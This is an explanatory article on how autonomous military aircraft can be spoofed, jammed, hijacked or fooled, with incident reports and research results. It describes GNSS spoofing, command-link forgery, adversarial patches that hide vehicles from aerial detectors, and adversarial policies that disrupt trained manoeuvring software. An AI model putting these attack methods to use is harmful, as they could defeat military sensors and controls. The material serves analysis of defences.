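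Shepard and his co-authors call the claim "highly questionable". The aircraft should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. Some experts have suggested that Iran jammed the military signals and the aircraft fell back on civil ones. That would work only if its designers had programmed such a fallback and the aircraft accepted the false position over its inertial unit's readings. Iran's possession of a nearly intact aircraft is consistent with the engineer's story, but also with a breakdown followed by a rough landing. The case isn't good evidence that anyone has steered a military aircraft to a chosen runway.

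### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic

The Baltic incidents involve long-range strike drones that carry explosives. These drones are much cheaper and simpler than a CCA, but they must also determine their position without a pilot's help.

In March 2026 drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours, while Ukraine was attacking the Russian oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga. On 7 May two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and struck an oil depot about 40 kilometres inside the border. They damaged four empty tanks and hurt nobody, but Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the strike (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026).

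On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. It was the first time an allied jet had downed one believed to be Ukrainian, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026). The next day another drone sent people in Vilnius to shelters and closed the airport. The incursions continued through the autumn. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

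Lithuania and Ukraine blame Russian spoofing or other electronic warfare. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in its Kaliningrad exclave, up from three in early 2025, and that they could reach 450 kilometres. He also said the interference peaked during Ukrainian drone attacks. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* reported his figures and that Moscow has often denied such accusations.

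The evidence for the interference is good. Defense News reports that researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado independently traced Baltic interference to two sites in Kaliningrad, both beside known Russian electronic-warfare units. The evidence that it diverted particular drones is weaker. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said his country's investigations had "proved" it, and Höller called his statement the strongest public confirmation so far. But Sybiha was explaining why Ukrainian weapons had hit a friendly country, and the reports include no flight data from him. In March, a Latvian officer said more cautiously that the drone in his country had probably gone off course or encountered electronic warfare.

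The figure of 450 kilometres mainly describes interference with high-flying aircraft. Ziarul de Gardă's *Un oficial din Lituania avertizează că Rusia poate falsifica semnalele GPS* explains that the regulator estimated it from disturbances in ADS-B, the signal aircraft use to broadcast their positions. Most aircraft that send it fly high. The interfering signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low aircraft from a distant transmitter. An antenna near the ground can reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from a little over 400 kilometres away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 40 kilometres, plus whatever the antenna's height adds. Ukraine's strike drones fly low to avoid radar, and Auvere is more than 500 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so the antennas that Lithuania counted probably did not divert the drone that hit the power station. Transmitters protecting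 the ports are a more likely cause.

It is even harder to establish whether Russia intends the drones to end up in NATO countries. Ukraine says it does. Russia denies steering them and accuses the Baltic states of helping with the attacks. In March Western officials were calling the incidents accidents, and Military Times noted that they could be a side effect of Russia defending its ports. Faragher's explanation of the westward turn is consistent with either intent or accident. If a false position puts a drone too far east, its autopilot flies west to correct the error, much as the helicopter at White Sands corrected for its false position. Ordinary navigation error could also contribute, since some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine and a drone aimed at Ust-Luga could reach Estonia by drifting only a few tens of kilometres off course.

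A false shift in position can hide within a good inertial unit's drift only if it is no faster than half a metre a second. At that rate, it would take about 22 hours to move an aircraft 40 kilometres. The drones that reached the Latvian depot must have accepted a much faster shift, or lost the satellite signals and drifted on poor inertial units. A combat jet with a better unit and a filter that uses it properly should be much harder to push across a border, but an error of a few hundred metres could still spoil an attack or an approach to a runway.

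### What the same signals might do to a fighter

Romano, Lo and colleagues (*Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, 2026) tested spoofing on a computer model of an F-16 that flew itself between set points. They had collected false tracks from real spoofing incidents around the world, most commonly circles, and fed similar ones to the model. In each run they chose which of four quantities the jet took from the false signal: horizontal position, velocity, altitude and heading (the direction it was pointing).

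A false position sent the jet the wrong way, but it crashed only when its heading also came from the false signal rather than an independent source. Most of the crashes on circular tracks were stalls. If the false track moved slowly, the control software tried to speed the jet up, and without a true velocity or heading the jet lost control. In one set of circular tests, the jet crashed between 56 and 207 seconds after the spoofing began, depending on where the false track was.

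The model had no cross-checks between sensors and no gradual takeover of the receiver, so it was easier to fool than a real fighter should be. The group also had to speed up the false tracks, because the F-16 in the model stalls at roughly 360 kilometres an hour and one circle observed near Smolensk moved at only about 200. A real jet could reject that signal with a simple speed check, because it could not be flying so slowly. The finding about heading is probably more general. An error in position can send an aircraft off course, and it can also cause a loss of control if the designers use satellite fixes to work out how the aircraft is flying.

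### Crews in the same interference

Crewed aircraft receive these false signals too. Lithuania estimated the range from disturbed broadcasts by passing aircraft, and Romano and colleagues used the same kind of broadcast to track interference worldwide. They found that the number of spoofing events kept rising to the end of 2025, although the share of flight time affected fell that year, perhaps because spoofing around Israel decreased.

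Several of the known cases involve politicians, whose flights attract attention. A Spanish military jet carrying the defence minister, Margarita Robles, had its GPS disturbed near Kaliningrad in 2025. The Insider reports that an RAF aircraft carrying the British defence secretary, John Healey, lost its GPS signal near the Russian border in 2026. Neither account describes the aircraft losing its way. Reuters notes that most modern airliners and large airports have other navigation aids, and Litreev calls the interference more of an inconvenience than a mortal danger, since aircraft can land without GPS.

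Crews on these flights could use radio beacons on the ground, and controllers could compare the aircraft's reported position with radar. A combat aircraft may have neither aid, because an enemy will try to jam or destroy them in a war, and there are none deep in hostile territory. Looking outside helps a crew on a clear day over a known coast, but is of little use at night, in cloud or over open sea.

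False terrain warnings can make pilots doubt real ones. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and tells the pilots to climb if a hill is in the way. A faked position can set off the warning over flat land or prevent it near a real mountain. Crews learn to obey these warnings immediately because in cloud they have no time to question them. After several false warnings in a region of heavy spoofing, a sensible pilot may start to doubt even a genuine one, since it sounds the same.

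A pilot doesn't have much chance of noticing a slow false shift either. The display usually shows the combined satellite and inertial position, so if the filter has accepted the false fixes, the flight looks normal. Humphreys's group took its equipment aboard a crewed yacht in the Mediterranean and broadcast faint false signals about 30 miles off Italy. Humphreys told UT Austin that he had not realised how possible it was to spoof a ship or how difficult the attack was to detect. A yacht moves slowly and its crew has time to think, so a pilot might do better or worse, but the test showed that having people on board does not guarantee that an attack will be noticed.

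The shootdown over Estonia contrasts with the yacht case. The Romanian F-16 found the drone despite operating in a region where Lithuania's map shows spoofing. Press.lv's *Как России удаётся перенаправлять украинские беспилотники в страны Балтии* reports that a Latvian control centre directed the jet and that the pilot identified the drone by eye before firing. No report says that the F-16 received false signals that day, but its pilot could have managed without an exact satellite position, using a working radio, a radar picture from the ground and a view of the target. The drone apparently had little else to guide it if satellite navigation failed.

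Engineers could give an autonomous jet most of the navigation aids a pilot has, including a radio beacon receiver, a camera and rules for when to distrust a satellite position. A pilot can also notice discrepancies that engineers didn't foresee, but this helps little when a faked signal shifts the position slowly, because a slow shift rarely produces such a discrepancy.

### Navigation that is harder to fake

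Encryption is the most direct defence against spoofing. Military GPS signals follow a secret pattern, so an attacker without the key cannot generate convincing fakes. The attacker might still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, and encryption does not prevent jamming. Civil signals could carry a digital signature that lets a receiver check where they came from. The proposals that existed in 2012 would have left five minutes between checks on each signal, and a fast aircraft can travel a considerable distance in that time. Humphreys still recommended funding such a signature in his testimony to Congress (Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*). He also warned that spoofing endangered crewed aircraft too and that even the best defences were not foolproof.

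Directional antennas help against both jamming and spoofing. Satellites are spread across the sky, while an enemy's transmitter is usually in one direction and close to the horizon. An antenna with several elements can combine their signals to receive almost nothing from that direction. It can block roughly one fewer transmitter than it has elements, so an enemy can respond by adding transmitters. Ukraine is putting these antennas on its newer long-range drones, along with cameras and backup inertial units, Defense News reports. Ukraine unveiled one such drone, the Sichen, in April 2026. Drones have continued to stray since, but nobody has said which models they were, so these incidents don't show whether the new equipment works.

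Aircraft can also navigate without satellites. A camera can compare the ground below with stored images, much as a pilot reads a map. NAWCAD, the US Navy's test centre for aircraft, demonstrated a related technique in 2026 (*US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*). An uncrewed aircraft flew mission tasks and landed on a pitching ship without GPS or a pilot's control. It recognised the ship's shape with an ordinary camera, and its software predicted how the deck would move. Such a landing is hard even for a pilot, and the Navy says the software is ready for trials on aircraft in the fleet. The announcement gives no figures for accuracy or failed attempts, and the test aircraft was much smaller than a CCA. Landing on a ship already in view is also a different problem from finding it across hundreds of kilometres of featureless water. Cloud can block a camera's view,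 and an enemy may be able to deceive the system.

Magnetic navigation would work over the sea and in cloud. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others, and an aircraft can find its position by comparing its measurements with a map of these differences. Jamming from far away is impractical because a magnet's field weakens with the cube of distance. The main difficulty is that the aircraft's own metal and electric currents disturb the measurement, often by more than the differences on the map. The aircraft also needs a good map of the area, which it may not have over enemy territory.

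After two hours without a usable satellite fix, a good inertial unit is off by about two nautical miles. That is accurate enough to get a jet back to the area around its base, so it needs a camera, a beacon or a genuine satellite signal only for the last few minutes. A small drone with a cheap unit gets lost much sooner and needs corrections throughout the flight.

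## What happens when the command link is cut or taken over?

An uncrewed aircraft with perfect navigation still needs a radio link to receive orders. An enemy can jam that link or try to send false orders over it. The harm depends on what the link was carrying.

When a crewed fighter's radios fail, its pilot can no longer hear warnings from controllers or divide up targets with other aircraft, but can still fly, fight and go home by a route agreed at the briefing.

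A remotely piloted aircraft loses its pilot when its command link is cut. When a Reaper is far from its base, that link runs through a satellite, often a commercial one. In *Accelerating Change*, Yuji and Bryce of the Air Force's 25th Attack Group call this dependence an "Achilles heel". They point out that America's opponents since 2001 could not effectively disrupt satellite links, while China and Russia are developing jammers and other weapons to do so. The Reaper's long service over Afghanistan is therefore poor evidence of how it would fare against either country. The satellite is one of many possible weak points. Maj. Gen. Suzanne Vautrinot, who commanded the Air Force's cyber defenders, said that the network for one remotely piloted aircraft has 40 to 80 points of potential vulnerability, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

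When the command link is cut, an autonomous aircraft loses supervision and cannot receive new orders. It can keep flying its patrol, but if a person must approve each shot, jamming the link prevents it from firing.

### What the aircraft does in silence

The software first has to decide that the link has gone. Signals drop out briefly all the time, for instance when a banking wing blocks the antenna, so the software starts a timer and declares a lost link only when the timer runs out. At 250 metres a second, a jet covers 7.5 kilometres during a 30-second timer. After that it follows a stored plan, which usually combines some of these steps:

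1. **Wait.** The aircraft circles until the signal returns, as it usually does in peacetime. In a war, the circle may keep it within range of the jammer and make its path easy for a missile crew to predict.
2. **Climb.** Height brings a distant ground station back into view over the curve of the Earth, but it also exposes the aircraft to enemy radar from farther away.
3. **Return.** The aircraft flies a stored route home. The enemy has then ended the mission without firing, and can lie in wait if the route is always the same. The aircraft also needs a trustworthy position, which the same enemy may be jamming or faking.
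4. **Land.** This needs an accurate position and a clear runway. A landing in the wrong place may hand the enemy an intact aircraft.
5. **Continue the task.** The aircraft carries on under its last orders, even if the reason for them has gone.

*UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization* says that even a remotely piloted aircraft "becomes autonomous" when it loses its link. It then depends on its own software, and nobody can correct its errors until the link returns. Other pilots may not know what it will do. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes the aircraft less predictable for air traffic controllers. An FAA study suggested telling controllers about a lost link within two minutes and keeping the aircraft from turning for at least four minutes after they receive its route.

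An aircraft's stored plan for a lost link can also fail. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its software should have brought it back to base, but it flew 23 miles north-northwest into restricted airspace. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it got to about 40 miles from Washington. The operators regained control after about half an hour by switching to another ground station.

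The Navy told FlightGlobal (2010) that a "software anomaly" had let the Fire Scout helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that the trigger was probably a command that arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start, which made the software abandon the routine. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then. Nobody attacked the Fire Scout, but an enemy who switched a jammer on and off would produce this timing far more often than chance does.

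A link that fails only partly can be worse than one that fails completely. On 6 August 2021, a workstation in North Dakota froze while controlling an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and the aircraft headed home on a stored route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, the aircraft's software did not begin the planned descent because a pilot on the ground had not cut the remaining connection in time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* adds that a separate crew handling the landing failed to notice that the aircraft was 4,000 feet too high. It overshot the base and crashed nearly seven miles away.

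Investigators cannot always tell whether a lost link caused a crash or resulted from another failure. A power failure on board, for example, would cut the link as completely as jamming. In August 2011, an EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk that relays communications, lost every data link over Afghanistan and crashed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that the controller followed the correct procedures and that the investigators found no clear cause.

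### Harder to jam, harder to recall

An enemy has less reason to jam an aircraft whose software can finish a task alone, but the aircraft is also harder for its own side to stop. Suppose a commander learns that friendly troops have moved into the area a jet is about to attack. If jamming blocks the recall order, the software cannot distinguish a blocked order from no order. A pilot out of radio contact might see the troops and hold fire, though pilots have misidentified friendly forces too.

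Designers can limit the danger by making permission to attack expire. A jet that may attack for only ten minutes after its last valid message can still travel 150 kilometres in that time. A shorter limit makes an unwanted attack less likely, but it lets the enemy end the mission with a shorter burst of jamming. The right limit depends on the task, because a jet that is only watching an area can safely continue for longer than one about to fire.

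When an aircraft can't be recalled, the last resort is to shoot it down. The Register describes a Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety procedures and did not respond to its operators. A crewed US fighter destroyed it before it crossed the border.

On 5 October 2024, Russia shot down its own S-70 Okhotnik with a jet near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is an uncrewed combat aircraft that weighs more than 20 tonnes and is meant to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter. Britain's defence ministry judged that Russia had probably lost control of it and fired only after trying to get it back, according to Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure*.

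Nobody has established why control of the S-70 failed. Analysts cited in BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought Ukrainian jamming was possible. Unnamed Russian officials blamed a malfunction on a test flight, but Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, notes that the wreckage contained munitions, which suggests a combat sortie. Kyiv Post (2024) cited radio intercepts that also described a malfunction. The incident is therefore weak evidence that jamming can defeat a combat drone. It is better evidence that stopping a drone after control fails can be risky. The Russians had to send a fighter into heavily defended airspace, and Ukrainian forces still recovered large pieces of the drone, as The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) reports.

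### Reading, blocking and forging

An enemy can listen to a link, block it or send commands over it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it, and authentication proves that the sender had the key.

| Enemy action | Effect of encryption | Effect of authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the link | Hides the content, though the enemy can still detect the transmission | None |
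| Blocking the link | None | None |
| Forging commands | Little, unless the system also authenticates them | The aircraft rejects commands from anyone without the key |

The best-known case of someone reading a drone's transmissions involves the Predator, an older relative of the Reaper. In December 2008 US forces captured a militant in Iraq whose laptop held video from American drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. The aircraft sent the video unencrypted, so a cheap commercial program could pick it up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* recounts that the US government had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war of the 1990s but assumed local opponents would not know how to exploit it.

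The militants could learn that someone was watching them, and from where. A senior official quoted in HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* said there was no evidence that they had jammed the aircraft or taken control. In December 2009 a defence official said the interception problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). Yet *UAV video remains free to download* (2012) reports that three years later the military was only 30 to 50 per cent of the way through encrypting the feeds, mainly because the equipment added weight. An autonomous jet can give an eavesdropper less to watch, because it does not need to send continuous video for remote steering.

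Encryption and authentication do not stop jamming, because a jammer can drown out a signal without decrypting or forging it. Radios resist jamming by hopping between frequencies in a secret pattern or by using directional antennas. A shorter link is also harder to jam. If a fighter is 20 kilometres from its drone and a jammer is 200 kilometres away, the fighter's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the jammer's when both transmit at equal power. A satellite link lacks this advantage, and an enemy can also jam the satellite's own receiver, which may serve many aircraft.

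To authenticate a command, the sender's equipment computes a short code, called a tag, from the message and a secret key. The aircraft repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the tags differ. A 64-bit tag has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an enemy guessing a thousand times a second would need hundreds of millions of years. Each message must also carry a number or time, or the enemy could record a genuine order and send it again later. Encryption alone does not prevent tampering, because with some methods an enemy can change a bit of the order by flipping a bit in the encrypted message, without being able to read either.

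On 29 October 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had seized control of an American MQM-170 Outlaw drone near the Strait of Hormuz and landed it undamaged. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran affirme avoir capturé un quatrième drone américain MQM-170* (2026) reports that by 16 November they claimed to have captured four drones of that model, with no independent evidence for the latest capture.

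Accounts of the American response to the October claim differ. Libertad Digital's *Irán dice que ha capturado un dron estadounidense MQM-170 cerca de Ormuz* (2026) says US Central Command called the claim false and denied any capture. Báo Mới's *Iran tuyên bố chiếm quyền điều khiển UAV trinh sát Mỹ* says a spokesman attacked the Guards' credibility but neither confirmed nor denied a loss. Iran released video of an intact drone on the ground, but a drone could also end up there intact after an engine failure or an automatic landing caused by jamming. Iran has published no technical details that would rule these out. The MQM-170 is mainly a practice target, with a reported price of $35,000, so even a proven capture would be weak evidence that a combat jet with authenticated commands could be taken over.

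### Malware at the ground station

An enemy who can't forge a tag may try to steal the key or use the computer that holds it. In September 2011, malware turned up at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew Predator and Reaper drones. *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that the malware recorded the pilots' keystrokes, that the base kept quiet about it for two weeks, and that the Air Force's cyber defenders learned of it from the press.

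The Air Force disputed both points. Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) says that the cyber defenders found the malware themselves on 15 September and then told the base. It describes the malware as a common program that steals login details and was not designed to transmit data. The infected computers supported the ground stations but were separate from the system that flies the aircraft.

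Public evidence does not show who noticed first, and nothing suggests that anyone took over an aircraft. The infected network was not connected to others, but the malware still got in, having reached portable drives that staff were allowed to use for moving files. Malware written to attack this network might have targeted something more valuable than login details. A compromised computer on the ground could send even an autonomous aircraft a false order with a valid authentication tag.

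### A few orders instead of steering

The F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in October sent broad instructions and left the manoeuvres to software. Such a link carries far less than a remote pilot's. A standard result by the mathematician Claude Shannon gives the most data that a noisy channel can carry:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the data rate in bits per second, B the width of the channel in hertz, S the signal power and N the noise power, including jamming. Take a channel 10 megahertz wide. Video at 5 million bits a second needs a signal at least 0.41 times as strong as the noise. An order of 1,000 bits, sent over one second, needs only 0.00007 times. In theory, the jammer must therefore be about 6,000 times stronger to block the order. Real radios fall short of this limit, and steering commands are also small, but a remote pilot can't use them well without the video.

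Each order matters more than a single steering command, however. The next genuine steering command corrects a false one within a fraction of a second, but an order to attack an area stands until it expires or someone cancels it. An enemy may also be able to do harm without forging an order, by jamming the leader's attempt to withdraw a genuine order to attack. The leader may not notice the jamming, because long silences are normal on such a link.

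Regular acknowledgements would reveal a problem with the command link, but they require the aircraft to transmit more. Sattler (2018), in *Aviation Artificial Intelligence*, warns that radio emissions make both remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft vulnerable to better enemy sensors.

Authentication also doesn't protect against a genuine order that is wrong. If a pilot selects the wrong area during a fight, the order will still have a valid authentication tag. The software can reject orders outside boundaries that planners set before take-off, and it can request confirmation before an attack. However, a fixed boundary may block a sensible order when the battle moves, and confirmation needs the link to work in both directions when an enemy has most reason to jam it.

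## Can an enemy fool the trained software in flight?

An aircraft that knows its position and has a genuine order can still fail if its software misreads its surroundings. An enemy might cause such a failure by changing what the sensors pick up, for example with a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof, or by flying in a way the tactical software handles badly. Nobody has publicly confirmed such an attack on a military aircraft in service. The measured results come from computer simulations and a few outdoor tests, mostly with cameras pointed down at cars.

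### How software learns from examples

An image recogniser is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the network labels example pictures correctly. A picture enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each point. Each layer of the network turns the list h that it receives into a new list:

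h′ = φ(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives a probability for each label.

During training, a number called the loss, L, measures how wrong the answer is. If the network gives a picture of an aircraft only a 20 per cent chance of being an aircraft, one common loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.1. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

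θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the weights and offsets, ∇L for the slope of the loss, and η for the size of the step. The computer repeats this over many batches of pictures.

Manoeuvring software can learn by practice instead. In reinforcement learning, a program flies in a simulator that gives a reward r for good results, such as getting behind an opponent, and a penalty for bad ones, such as hitting the ground. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make this total as large as possible:

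J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E means the average over many practice flights, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the program acts ten times a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

Both methods shape the software's behaviour only for the kinds of input that occurred in training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys research showing that a network's performance can drop sharply when its inputs differ from its training data. The network still has to produce an answer. The Air Force's Will Roper told FlightGlobal in 2020 that such software cannot tell when its choice is "shallow or forced". A pilot who sees an unfamiliar shape can take a closer look. Engineers can program an aircraft to do the same when the network's confidence is low,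 but this does not help when the network has high confidence in a wrong answer.

### Small changes that add up

To turn a picture x into an adversarial example, an altered input that the software misreads, the attacker looks for a list of changes d that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here f is the trained network, y is the correct label, and L is the same loss as in training. Each dᵢ is the change to one number in the picture, and ε is the largest change allowed, which the attacker can make small enough that a person won't notice the changes. The attacker changes the picture to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed pictures.

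Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 256 by 256 points contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose the network multiplied each number by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and added the results. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.01 would typically shift the total by about 0.004, because the changes would mostly cancel. An attacker who matched the direction of every change to the sign of its weight would shift the total by almost 2, over 400 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but the same effect helps explain their sensitivity to tiny changes.

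An enemy outside the aircraft can change the scene in front of its camera, but cannot edit the images directly. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern placed in the scene to fool the software. It can be conspicuous, but it covers only a small area and has to work from many positions. The attacker therefore optimises it over many pictures, with random changes in size, rotation and brightness. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) also penalised unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points.

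### Patches seen from above

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test on aircraft. The group, which included the Dutch defence ministry, inserted patches digitally into overhead images of parked aeroplanes and never used a printed one. They measured average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most of the aircraft and raises few false alarms. Because any patch hides part of an aircraft, they compared each design with random noise of the same size.

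A patch covering about 1 per cent of the rectangle around each aircraft cut average precision to 37.8 per cent, while noise left it at 94.0 per cent. A patch covering about 4 per cent of the rectangle cut it to 5.6 per cent, but noise of that size alone cut it to 52.3 per cent. Placing the patch beside the aircraft had much less effect, with average precision at 83.3 per cent against 99.0 per cent. Adhikari and colleagues expected printed patches to work similarly but had not tested any.

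Du and colleagues printed their patches and put them on car roofs, or laid them in strips on the ground around a car. They then photographed the cars from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. In one example, strips around a car cut the detector's confidence that an object was there from 0.914 to 0.288. Roof patches cut the confidence for two other cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. These are selected examples, but they show that the patches can still work after being printed and photographed.

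Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report fuller results for what appears to be the same outdoor experiment, so their work should not count as independent confirmation. At 40 metres, roof patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual level. At 60 metres, they cut it to 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in sunlight, and to 21 per cent in one test in shade. Strips around the car lowered confidence most in digital tests but did worse than roof patches outdoors. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, reported that patterns around the target worked well in physical tests, so the best placement probably depends on the detector and the scene.

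Woo and Lee also tested digital patches with simulated weather. Rain, fog, snow and changes of light reduced the detector's average precision from 56 to 34 per cent even without a patch. With a roof patch, it was about 6 per cent in normal pictures and 7 per cent in the altered ones, so bad weather gave the detector no real protection against the patch. A random pattern on the roof cut precision in normal pictures to 20 per cent. This was nearly three-quarters of the drop caused by the optimised patch, but the random pattern caused only about two-fifths as much loss of confidence. Much of a patch's effect can therefore come from simply covering the roof.

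Patches were less effective in the most careful recent work. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours a particular printer could produce and allowed only those in the patch. They tested two-metre roof decals in simulation, on vehicles they had not used to design the decals. Against one network that marks out vehicles in a picture, the success rate fell from 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, it was 29 per cent from almost directly overhead and zero at angles of more than 60 degrees from vertical. Light mattered less, with success rates of 17 per cent in the morning, 12 at midday and 11 in the evening.

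Shrestha and colleagues then put printed decals on two toy-sized metal vehicles. They took 21 pairs of pictures at distances equivalent to the simulated heights, and no attack succeeded. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row. The simulated rate was lower, at 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether the decals worked less well in reality than in simulation. It is also weak evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

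These results may differ from the earlier outdoor ones partly because the patches had to work across different ranges of scenes and views. Du and colleagues designed their patches using pictures of the same street and car park where they later tested them. Shrestha and colleagues found that printable patches made for individual pictures succeeded in all 24 pictures they tried, while one decal meant for every vehicle and view succeeded in 42 per cent of them. An aircraft in flight keeps changing its view, which should favour the defender. If a patch hid a vehicle in 69 per cent of looks and each look were independent, it would hide the vehicle in ten looks in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. Successive video frames are very similar, however, so the real advantage is smaller.

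The number of pixels the patch covers in the picture matters more than the distance, so these heights do not translate directly into combat ranges. In a typical simulated picture, the two-metre patch was about 36 pixels wide. If the same camera were ten times farther away, the patch would be fewer than four pixels wide and would lose nearly all its detail. A telephoto lens would restore that detail, so a camera that can recognise a distant target may also be able to pick up the patch on it.

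The attacker also needs to know the target software, or something close to it. Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the network, which an enemy might get if the network was open-source or if the enemy obtained an aircraft. A patch made for one network can work on another, but unreliably. Shrestha and colleagues' decals succeeded about 78 per cent of the time against one network that had not been used to design them, and less than 2 per cent of the time against another.

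Defenders can also look for the patch itself. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) reports that older patches were "trivial to detect" and that most of 24 new ones were easier to detect than the vehicles they covered. Two black-and-white patches mostly went undetected because they differed too much from the patches used to train the patch detector. Detecting a patch is a good reason to inspect whatever is under it more closely.

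### Opponents that learn the software's habits

A policy that steers an aircraft can fail even if its sensors work perfectly, because an enemy may find manoeuvres that lead it into situations it handles badly. Researchers call a program that has learned such manoeuvres an adversarial policy. The victim's weights stay fixed while the attacker trains, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker plays against the victim repeatedly and receives a reward whenever the victim does badly.

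*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the attacker has no access to the victim's code and influences the victim only through its own moves. In one test game, two simulated wrestlers try to push each other out of a ring. A language model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's reward, adding, for instance, a bonus for unbalancing the victim. The method also identified the moments when a bad action would harm the victim most, and gave the attacker extra reward for exploiting them. However, the attacker could see everything the victim observed, which an enemy pilot usually could not.

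An attacker can disrupt the software without joining the fight. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained apparently neutral bystanders to disrupt programs playing the strategy game StarCraft II. They rewarded the bystanders when the victims suffered damage or took longer to finish their task. On four maps, the victims' win rates fell by 87 to 96 per cent. In two driving simulations, success fell by 80 per cent on a motorway and 40 per cent at a junction. A comparable bystander in the air might be a cheap drone that loiters near a patrol area without attacking, which the software might be programmed to leave alone.

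Air combat would make this kind of attack harder. On one StarCraft map, the bystanders needed about two million practice games. No enemy will get two million flights against a real jet, so it would have to practise in a simulator against a copy of the tactical software, or a good imitation. The moves would also have to work in a real aircraft, with limited fuel and turning ability and only a rough idea of where the victim is. A pilot who tries a trick that fails may be shot down. If the Air Force can change the software overnight, a weakness that took months to find may be gone by the next flight.

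Jets with the same software should respond to the same situation in much the same way, which gives the enemy one advantage. An enemy who survives an encounter with one jet learns something about the others. Opponents study pilots' habits too, but two pilots rarely have exactly the same ones.

### False readings and altered commands

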